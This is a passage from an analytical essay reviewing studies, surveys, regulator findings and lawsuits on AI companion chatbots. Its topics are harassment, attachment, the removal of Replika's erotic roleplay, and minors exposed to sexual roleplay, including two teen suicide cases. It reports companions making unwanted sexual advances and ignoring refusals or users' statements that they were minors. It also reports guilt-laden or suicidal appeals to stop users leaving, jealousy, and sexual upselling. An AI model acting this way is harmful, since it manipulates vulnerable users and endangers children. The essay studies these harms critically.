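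Some users who complained said the companies blamed them. The Nomi user described a lead developer telling people on the product's forum that they must have said something for the AI to pick up on. A Replika moderator suggested to another participant that they had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions. Such replies may sometimes be correct, since a user's messages shape what the chatbot says next. The study also did not include the companies' accounts. Still, a provider that can examine the conversation and the model is much better placed to find the cause than a customer who has only the chat.

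Some participants also complained about filters. One said that filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health. Another felt punished when ChatGPT's safety system changed the tone of its replies. Reddit users in general are similarly divided. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted posts about AI romance and put 665 of them (20.2%) in a group about risky or unwanted behaviour, which included unsolicited sexual advances. But other posters complained that a new filter had made their AI partner cold.

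All 20 of Eom and colleagues' participants belonged to online communities about companions, and most were still attached to the products, so the sample leaves out people who quit after one bad experience. The interviews show how unwanted content can affect someone and how companies may respond, but "most pervasive" describes these 20 people's accounts, not those of users in general.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) heard similar accounts from younger adults for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had begun a relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Some companions started unwanted sexual interactions, and some were possessive. One advance was apparently welcome. A man using ChatGPT had set a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, and the companion came in and climbed into his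 bed. He later began a relationship with it that was ongoing when he was interviewed, though another user might have reported the same message as harassment.

### Whether software can harass anyone

That contrast gives some support to people who think "harassment" is the wrong word. They can say that harassment is something one person does to another while knowing, or having reason to know, that it is unwelcome. If Véliz is right about machines, Replika has no such knowledge. Calling the software a harasser would then be a metaphor, and a convenient one for a company that wants to blame the bot. A chatbot also lacks the power of a harassing manager, who can dismiss an employee for refusing, and the user can delete the app.

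Namvarpour and colleagues define AI-induced sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour by an AI system that creates a hostile environment, violates a user's boundaries or causes emotional distress. They accept that the software has no intentions and attribute its behaviour to training data, bias and faulty design, but they point out that reviewers reacted much as victims of human harassers do, and that one system can harass thousands of people at once. On power, they compare users who endure advances because they depend on the app for support with workers who endure a harassing boss. The comparison is weak for someone who installed Replika yesterday, but stronger for a lonely person who would lose months of conversations and what they see as their only confidant.

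The definition is too broad in one respect, because it treats distress alone as enough for harassment. A single mild compliment could count if it upset a user who had given no sign of objecting. The user's experience shows that something unwelcome happened, but a complaint against a person or company also requires that they could reasonably have prevented it.

A provider can be responsible for harassment even if its chatbot has no intentions. Suppose an employer installs a machine in the staff room that plays recorded sexual remarks, and leaves it running after the staff object. The employer has harassed the staff, even though the machine intends nothing. Replika is less predictable than a recording, so its provider might fairly plead ignorance about the first strange message, but not after years of public reviews describing the same behaviour. With upselling, the provider can be responsible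 without having ignored a warning, because if the reviewers' accounts are accurate, the sexual advance was part of the sales method.

Namvarpour and colleagues also point to Replika's advertisements from the summer of 2024, which promoted flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies. These appeared after the reviews in the study, so they are weak evidence of what the company intended in 2022. But they do show that the company used sexual attention as a selling point and didn't treat it only as a fault to remove.

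Zhang and colleagues classify an AI by its role in the harm. It is a perpetrator when it starts and carries out the harm, an instigator when it starts the harm by encouraging the user, a facilitator when it helps with harm the user began, and an enabler when it only approves or fails to object. They write that an AI acting as perpetrator bears the most responsibility. That is hard to accept if software cannot deserve blame, but the labels are still useful for judging companies. An unprovoked advance suggests a problem in the training, tuning or persona, whereas joining in with a harmful request suggests a missing safeguard.

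The objection about intent does hold when someone runs a downloaded model at home with a persona she wrote herself. An unwanted advance may distress her as much as one on Replika would, but nobody has harassed her unless the developer was careless.

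## Attachment, dependence and the loss of a companion

Some users stay with companions that upset them because they have grown attached, even though they could delete the app. Attachment is not a harm in itself, since people also grow attached to friends, pets and characters in novels. It becomes dependence when a user finds it hard to stop using the app and keeps going back even though it does her little good or crowds out things she cares about more.

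### How attachment may build

Suppose Dana first opens the app late at night because none of her friends is awake. Rowan always answers, so she gets used to turning to him after a bad day. She tells him things she has told nobody else, and feels known when a later message mentions them. He nearly always takes her side. Their sexual scenes add a physical reward, which she may come to associate with opening the app. She spends these evenings with Rowan instead of other people, so she gets less practice with partners who can be tired, bored or unwilling. Other people then start to seem like hard work, and she opens the app more often.

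Researchers have tested some of these steps, but others are still assumptions.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Constant availability | Users describe it in interviews, but the main trials did not vary it |
| Disclosure | Two large trials tested personal conversation and got conflicting results |
| Agreement | Users describe it in interviews; one trial tested warmth, which is related |
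| Sexual reward | Assumed; the main trials had no sexual condition |
| Less time with people | Two trials found that AI use reduced contact with people |
| Weaker social skills | Assumed; some users say their skills improved |

The interviews make the untested steps easier to believe. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that she had described herself to her companion as someone who gave up easily. It replied that retreating was "a very smart thing to do", and afterwards she trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often. Another woman had told her Replika that she was worried about still being single at college. Its reply included "you have me", and from then on it seemed to her less like a tool and more like a person.

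### What randomised trials found

In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 adults to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life.

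People assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier than people who could choose their topics (β = 0.03), but slightly less dependent (β = −0.06). β is a regression coefficient, which here estimates the difference between the two groups. Loneliness and socialising both fell a little across the whole sample, but there was no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the time of year could explain both changes.

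People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier (β = 0.03), socialised less (β = −0.05) and were more dependent (β = 0.10), and this result drew the most concern. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so the trial did not test whether longer use caused these differences. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. The trial had no romantic or sexual condition, so it provides little evidence about someone like Dana.

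*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people become more attached to a warmer chatbot. The researchers adjusted an open-weight model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and confided in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics.

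On 100-point scales, people who used the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and 6 points more interest in future AI companionship, than people who used the colder ones. But while people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, they rated them only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The researchers compare this to patterns in addiction, where someone wants a thing more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. About one extra person showed it for every 11 who had personal conversations with a warm version instead of political ones with a cold version.

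Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. It improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Letting the model draw on earlier chats had little effect on attachment, which is surprising given how heavily companion apps advertise memory.

Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversation raised reliance on the chatbot by almost 9 points, whereas Fang and colleagues found that it slightly lowered dependence. The different comparison groups may explain the conflict. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with a free choice of topic, so the comparison group could talk about whatever absorbed them most. Kirk and colleagues compared personal topics with British policy debates, which probably inspire less attachment.

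In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on a separate measure of social health did not show this. Nobody had to pay for the app, so many participants presumably never saw Replika's paid romantic modes.

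Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had 296 first-year students text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write a short journal entry each day. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that after two weeks, only those who texted another student were less lonely. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

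In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and lowered mood and life satisfaction. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that those in the chatbot group ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. They still rated the conversations as pleasant. However, they had been told to have these conversations, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

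Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and that group met more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Since 84% had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, chatbots may reduce contact with people even when users have no attachment to them.

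None of these trials assigned anyone to romantic or sexual chat. Chen and Hiniker cite one that comes closer, *Love, Actually?* (2026) by Jiang and colleagues. It found that, for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people.

### Surveys and posts from companion users

Surveys can reach people who chose a companion for themselves, often long before the study. In the survey of Character.AI users described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among people whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship (β = −0.48). The link was stronger among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot to them. But heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount.

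*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The second survey measured all three at once, so it cannot show which changed first. Involvement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. Only 3.6% of those still using chatbots described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

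Willoughby and colleagues' survey of young adults focused on romantic use. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, people who talked romantically with chatbots while in a human relationship reported less stability and poorer communication with their partners. Most regular users had not fully told their partners about it. But an unhappy relationship could be why someone turned to a chatbot. PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* describes a US survey that asked how far people's use involved sexual behaviour. But the link with poorer mental health is for romantic use as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of sexual behaviour.

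Posts by users add detail but are weaker evidence. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with companions from 248,830 posts on seven Reddit forums. They sorted the accounts by the role the companion played and looked for signs of behavioural addiction. With companions in the role of romantic partner, the signs included using the companion to change one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to the rest of life appeared more often with companions in the role of coach (25%) or guardian (19%). The researchers inferred these signs from the text and diagnosed nobody. Using a companion to change one's mood does not necessarily indicate addiction, since people commonly listen to music for the same reason.

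### Why heavy use and loneliness may go together

Suppose Dana's closest friend moves abroad in March. Dana is lonely and starts talking to Rowan, an AI companion, for two hours a night. A survey in April would record her as a lonely heavy user. It would record the same thing if Dana had become absorbed in Rowan first and then stopped answering her friend's calls, so the survey alone can't show whether Rowan made her lonely.

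Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, reports that the results suggest lonely people turned to chatbots for company and that this use may then have made them lonelier. However, an illness or a divorce could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The French trial largely avoids this problem because it assigned people to use the chatbot at random. It is therefore better evidence that personal conversations with AI can increase loneliness, although it cannot show what happens to people who already love their companions.

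### What users gain

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that companions relieved loneliness for a while, and its published abstract (2026) says they did so about as well as human interaction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger.

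This is compatible with the French result, because a conversation can make someone feel better that night even if a month of such conversations leads her to see her friends less. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research with a similar pattern.

Temporary relief may matter a lot to someone with no friends to have dinner with. Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. These users cannot know what would have happened without it, but if even some of them are right, the benefit is very large.

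It is less clear that companions make up for a lack of human contact over time. Zhang and colleagues' first survey found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. But the link between a small network and low well-being was no weaker among people who used them this way. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews research suggesting that companions can help isolated people feel heard, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can make loneliness worse, especially among people with little human support.

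*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes 16 young adults who had dated AI companions. They reported better well-being, fewer symptoms of mental illness and new social skills, and some said the relationship gave them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. They also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit and said they had become less interested in dating people. A quarter made statements suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

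Evidence about disabled users is mostly individual testimony. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews about breaking up, a 20-year-old autistic man said that his AI companion understood his autism and his family did not. The companion claimed to be autistic too, and to have had the same trouble with its own family. He said this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A critic could call it deception, since the shared experience was invented, but it gave him a kind of recognition he wasn't getting at home.

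Sexual exploration is another plausible benefit, and Kieserman and colleagues cite research in which chatbots helped people with it. Someone unsure of her orientation can try out a scene without disappointing a partner or explaining herself to anyone. Text also carries no risk of pregnancy or infection. A person recovering from sexual abuse might value being able to set the pace and end a scene at any time, but that requires software that stops when she tells it to, and Replika did not always stop. The trials were not designed to test either use, so the support for them comes mainly from reasoning and users' accounts.

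### Companions that discourage leaving

Some companions produce text that makes leaving harder. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, as evidence that chatbots make manipulative emotional appeals and act disappointed when users go. These appeals work against a decision the user has just made.

In Chen and Hiniker's own study, six of the 16 participants had ended their AI relationship. The woman whose Replika had written "you have me" decided to delete the app after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion wrote that it had missed her.

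The worst case involved a Character.AI persona that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. It called the participant an idiot and told her to change out of a dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened suicide. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Some companions also competed with people for the user's attention. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend's city, her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another woman's companion would block her during arguments. Making up with it used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

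Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships and get them to serve the product's interests instead of their own. They conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. But their evidence comes from users and excerpts of chats, which cannot show what a company intended. A language model playing an unstable, jealous lover might threaten suicide simply because such characters do so in fiction. But someone had to build the features that the notifications and sexual upselling depend on.

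A provider can reduce the problem whatever its cause. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it. Companions sometimes do something like this already. The Replika that had said it missed its user also once encouraged her to go out and talk to people, but added that she would always have it until then.

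### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Replika's users lost erotic roleplay with their companions in February 2023, through no choice of their own. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere.

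Erotic roleplay had been part of a subscription that cost $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life. Companions now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". The company had not warned users, who did not know why their companions had changed or whether the change was permanent. Many wrote about rejection and heartbreak. *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes a user who compared the change to being in love with someone who then "got a damn lobotomy". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

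De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction by collecting 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and using software to classify their tone. Positive posts rose from about 24 a day before the update to 60 afterwards, and negative posts rose from about 23 to 141. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by about one point over the same weeks of 2022. It did not rise after a different Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons make it very likely that the removal caused the rise in negativity.

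The posts are weaker evidence of how badly the change hurt people. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, a finding that seems to come from the same research. If those shares refer to the same set of posts, the number rose from about 4 to about 63. People who were upset had more reason to post, and counting posts cannot show how any one user's health changed. It also cannot separate the loss of sex from the loss of a familiar character, since users who had never paid for erotic roleplay also said that their companion's personality had changed.

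De Freitas and colleagues ran two surveys that help explain the strength of feeling. In one, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated themselves closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. In the other, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn losing various things for good. Replika averaged 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Both samples came from online communities of Replika users, and the company's chief executive helped publicise the second survey, so casual users would probably give lower ratings.

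On 24 March the company let users go back to the earlier version of their companion, which allowed erotic roleplay, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

### Ending a risky feature without abandoning its users

The company had good reason to act, and harassment complaints fell sharply afterwards. Attachment cannot give users a permanent right to a feature, because a company could then shield a harmful product from restrictions by getting enough people to love it. But the company had sold romantic relationships, some with lifetime subscriptions, and it could have foreseen that customers would grieve when their partners suddenly changed.

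Lange argues that a company owes its users advance notice. Notice would have let people prepare, but it probably would not have spared them all distress. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, although people had signed up for a study lasting only a month. The tone of the ending may matter too. Of the participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A Replika that had been affectionate for years and then changed the subject might well hurt more than one that explained the change and acknowledged the user's disappointment.

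A company can also keep a feature for existing users and withhold it from new ones, as Replika eventually did. This spares people who are already attached from losing the feature, but leaves them exposed to its risks. In Replika's case the concern was children, and a sign-up date doesn't show a user's age, so the company had to rely on its new age checks to protect children among the earlier users. Restoring erotic roleplay put some of those children back at risk unless the checks worked, and if they did work, the company could have kept the feature for adults all along and avoided much of the distress.

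## Sexual roleplay with children and teenagers

Adults disagree about whether erotic roleplay with a chatbot is good for them, but hardly anyone argues that companies should offer it to children. The reasons against doing so need some care, because people mostly developed them with human adults in mind.

### Why age matters

Sex between an adult and a young person below the age of consent is unlawful even if the young person agrees to it. One reason is capacity, which Eskens lists among the conditions for valid consent. A child often cannot weigh what sex involves, and an adult can easily steer her. These laws cover acts between people, so a chatbot that plays a sexual scene with a 13-year-old does not break them as an adult would. The reasoning still counts against the company, because a provider whose customer is 13 cannot say in its defence, as Dana's provider can, that an adult chose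 the scenes.

Many legal systems make exceptions to age-of-consent laws for teenagers who are close in age, partly because neither has much power over the other. That reason is hard to apply to a company that runs the character, stores the conversations and sells the subscription, since it would have more power over a teenager than a classmate would.

Teenagers may also be easier for a chatbot to influence. The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, quotes a health advisory from the American Psychological Association, which warns that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them and why, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding. The association expects them to be especially trusting of characters that present themselves as friends or mentors.

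Sexual roleplay may also affect what teenagers learn about consent. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a 2026 study of teenagers' Reddit posts, argues that a chatbot that carries on after a clear refusal may present consent as negotiable. An adult has usually learned elsewhere what a refusal means, but a 14-year-old may have little other experience to draw on. The study did not test whether teenagers come to see consent this way, and some may conclude that the software is broken. But a company would need a very good reason to take even a small risk of this kind with a child.

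Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, a report from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, note that exploring sexuality is a normal part of growing up and that some children may be using AI to do it. One of the Reddit users said that practising romantic conversations with a character had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another had worked out their gender by trying different pronouns in a chat. These are good reasons to let a chatbot answer a teenager's questions about sex or help her plan how to ask someone out, but much weaker reasons to let it play her sexual partner.

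### Three problems with different remedies

Public debate often runs together three problems that call for different safeguards:

- A minor takes part in sexual roleplay. The user is the child at risk, so the provider needs to know the user's age.
- An adult uses a chatbot to generate sexual content about minors. Confirming that the user is an adult does not help, so the provider has to check the prompts and replies.
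- Someone creates a persona that is presented as a child and offers it for sexual conversation. The provider can often find it from its description, before anyone has talked to it.

The problems can overlap. A 15-year-old may start a romance with a character who is also supposed to be 15, and an adult may later start a chat with the same character. Graphika counted more than 10,000 chatbots with sexualised personas of minors.

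Content that depicts a real child wrongs that child, who could not have consented to it. The case for banning content about invented children has to rest on other grounds. Sparrow's argument about what simulated rape expresses applies here too, and an abuser could show such material to a real child to make abuse seem ordinary. Some people suggest that fictional material might keep a few users from harming anyone, but as Eskens noted of substitutes in general, researchers have hardly studied this.

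Under Australian law, child sexual exploitation material includes text and AI-generated material, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The regulator asked four companion companies how many reports of such material or activity they had confirmed as breaches of their terms between July and September 2025. Character.AI answered 1,527, Chub AI 47, Chai 8 and Nomi 2. These counts don't reliably show which service has the most such material or activity, because they also depend on how many people use each service and how easy reporting is.

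The companies also penalised users differently. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate such material, which eSafety considered inadequate for something unlawful. Character.AI banned or suspended users when its model produced new material of this kind, but not when they only asked for it.

Minors also sometimes make sexual content about other minors. In a survey of US high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, 12% had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the 2024–25 school year. Many students can hear about the same incident, so this figure does not measure how many people were victims.

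### How many young people encounter it

Four surveys give some idea of the scale. One is the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues, and another is the Center for Democracy and Technology's, published as *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). The US non-profit Common Sense Media published the other two, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) and *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* is the full report of the survey behind the 72% figure.

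| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | 1,047 Australians aged 13 to 17 who had used an AI assistant or companion, February–March 2026 | Whether an AI had ever shared a nude or sexual image or video, or chatted "about kissing or sex" | 7% for any of these; 4% for the chat |
| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 US students in grades 9 to 12, June–August 2025 | Whether they or a friend had used AI "to have a romantic relationship" in the past school year | 19% |
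| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, April–May 2025 | How they used or viewed AI companions, with "romantic or flirtatious interactions" as one option | 8% |
| Common Sense Media | 823 US chatbot users aged 9 to 17, March 2026 | Whether a chatbot had said or shown something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age" | 17% |

Only the Australian researchers asked directly about sexual content. If their sample is representative, their 4% equals about 50,000 Australian teenagers. Their question combined kissing and sex, and they did not ask whether the teenager or the chatbot started it. They recruited children through their parents from a commercial panel, and some may have kept quiet about it. The fieldwork ended just before 9 March 2026, when new Australian rules began requiring AI services to keep sexual material away from minors.

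Romantic use seems to be about equally common in both countries. In Australia, 7% of users aged 13 to 15 and 8% of those aged 16 and 17 had used an AI to flirt, be romantic or date. The figure was 21% among teenagers who were gay, bisexual, otherwise sexually diverse or still working out their sexuality, compared with 5% among straight teenagers. The 21% represents only about 18 of 86 people, but a large difference would not be surprising, since these teenagers may have fewer people around them to date or to ask.

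The 19% from *Hand in Hand* counts romantic relationships with AI that students reported for a friend as well as for themselves, so it is not the share of students who have had one. The figure was 32% among students who said their school used AI in many ways and 9% among those who said it used AI little or not at all. This difference does not show that using AI at school leads to romantic relationships with it, because students who use AI more may also notice more of it at school or have friends who use it more.

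The 17% is the broadest measure, since a child might be thinking of violence, swearing or advice about dieting. Only 33% of these children had told a trusted adult about the latest incident, and 53% had not. In Australia, 52% of the children who used AI were unsure how many of their tools had a way to report content. A provider or parent who waits for complaints will therefore miss many of these incidents.

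### What teenagers describe

The study of Reddit posts gives detail that surveys cannot. Its researchers searched 895,600 posts from 260 forums for terms related to attachment and overuse, then used a language model to judge which posts 13- to 17-year-olds had probably written. They grouped the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, by theme.

In one account, a character began flirting during a roleplay. The user said they were under age, but it continued with sexual language and unwanted touching of the user's character. Another user told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue. A third user set up a character as a parent, but the character kept turning the relationship sexual. One user resorted to editing the chatbot's messages to remove the advances.

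As with Replika's response to "STOP", the model may have treated "I'm under age" as a line in the story. Separate software could detect such statements and end the scene. This would sometimes interrupt an adult whose character is lying about her age, but that is a minor drawback.

Some of the posters wanted such limits. One recommended sensible restrictions for younger users and a block on sexual material. Others objected to losing access altogether, and one said the app had helped them manage their mental health until it locked them out for being a minor.

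The researchers put 801 posts, a fifth of the total, in a group about gendered and sexual behaviour by chatbots. This does not mean that a fifth of teenagers have had this experience, because the group also includes complaints such as a character getting someone's pronouns wrong, and the search favoured people with strong attachments or problems. The posters' ages are also uncertain. When the researchers checked the model's judgements on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it had labelled as teenage were correct by their standard, but that standard was also based on reading the text, and nobody verified the ages. The quotations are paraphrases and leave out what the user had written before the chatbot misbehaved.

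### Adults posing as minors

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by opening an account in a child's name and recording everything. Two US campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published the best-known test of this kind in September 2025. Adult researchers used Character.AI accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for 50 hours in total. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions.

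This is strong evidence that Character.AI's safeguards for minors were failing at the time, but weak evidence of what an ordinary child would encounter, because the testers were looking for problems. They chose the characters, decided what to say and judged for themselves what was harmful. The results also don't carry over to other products, since Snapchat's My AI rejected every advance in BEUC's test.

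Meta made a similar objection when *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that its chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with users who identified themselves as minors. The company called the newspaper's testing "manufactured" and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's replies to under-18s over 30 days. This suggests that most teenagers' chats were about other things, but it doesn't show how many children received sexual replies. A product with millions of young users could produce many such replies at that rate, and Meta decided what counted as sexual.

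Later tests have focused on whether children can access the chatbots at all. The Commonwealth of Kentucky cites a December 2025 *60 Minutes* broadcast in which researchers used a false age to access Character.AI after the company had announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s.

### Meta's rules on "sensual" chats

Outsiders have to guess what most companies intended from how their companion chatbots behave, but they could read Meta's rules. Two weeks before its report on Meta's celebrity chatbots, Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including its chief ethicist.

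One passage said it was acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and they said that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal ones. Even so, the people who wrote and approved the rules had to decide what to permit, and they permitted romantic conversations with children.

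Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and conceded that it had enforced those policies inconsistently. The passages seem unlikely to have been an ordinary mistake if three departments had approved them, though people may well approve 200 pages without reading every example.

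The document shows what Meta permitted, but it doesn't record conversations, so we can't tell from it how many children had a romantic chat with a Meta chatbot or whether any came to harm. It probably did affect what the chatbots wrote, because staff who are told to accept a kind of reply have one less reason to train the model not to produce it.

At the end of August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and that it would limit which characters teenagers could use. It called these measures temporary. In January 2026, it announced it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether while it built a new version with parental controls.

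Meta's employees discussed in writing what a chatbot should be allowed to say to children, and they settled on an answer. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody is responsible for what a chatbot says, whether or not a language model can itself owe a child anything.

### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google. Kentucky recounts her complaint in its own and describes hers as the first wrongful-death suit against Character.AI.

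According to the family, Sewell began using the app when he was 14. His parents had limited his internet access when he was younger and had warned him about predatory strangers and bullying, but they had never heard of language models. Within a month or two they noticed that he was withdrawn and spent more time alone in his bedroom. He began to have trouble at school and was diagnosed with anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. He was also paying $9.99 a month for the premium version of the app.

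According to the complaint, he had highly sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and a chatbot encouraged him to be with it exclusively. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without Dany, the character he felt he had fallen in love with. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot allegedly echoed them. The police report describes him exchanging messages with Dany immediately before he died.

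Character.AI disputed part of this account, telling CBS News in 2024 that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit and that the most graphic ones were his own words. The app did let users edit replies. If the company is right, its model did not write the most graphic text, but a 14-year-old was still taking part in sexual roleplay on its service, including by editing replies.

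The chat logs, the journal and the police report are good evidence that Sewell was deeply attached to a chatbot and was using it at the end of his life. The claims that the app's design caused his death, and that the company and its founders knew it was dangerous for children, remain allegations. The companies agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury has decided either point.

A trial could have settled who was legally liable, but one boy's history isn't enough to establish what would have happened without the app. The chats may have made him ill, or an illness already developing may have made him withdraw from people and turn to the chats. Both could be true, with each making the other worse. If the app contributed, the sexual content may have mattered less than the hours he spent alone or the lack of an effective response when he mentioned suicide. These possibilities don't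 clear the company, because a product can be one of several causes.

In a second case, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued in September 2025, alleging that several Character.AI chatbots had sexual conversations with her, some of which described violence. *60 Minutes* reported that she had told the app 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that it never alerted her parents or sought help for her. The two cases are alike in important ways, but both came to light because a child had died. Among Character.AI's millions of users, some young people would die by suicide even if the app had no effect on them. To estimate its effect, researchers would therefore have to compare teenagers who used it with similar teenagers who did not.

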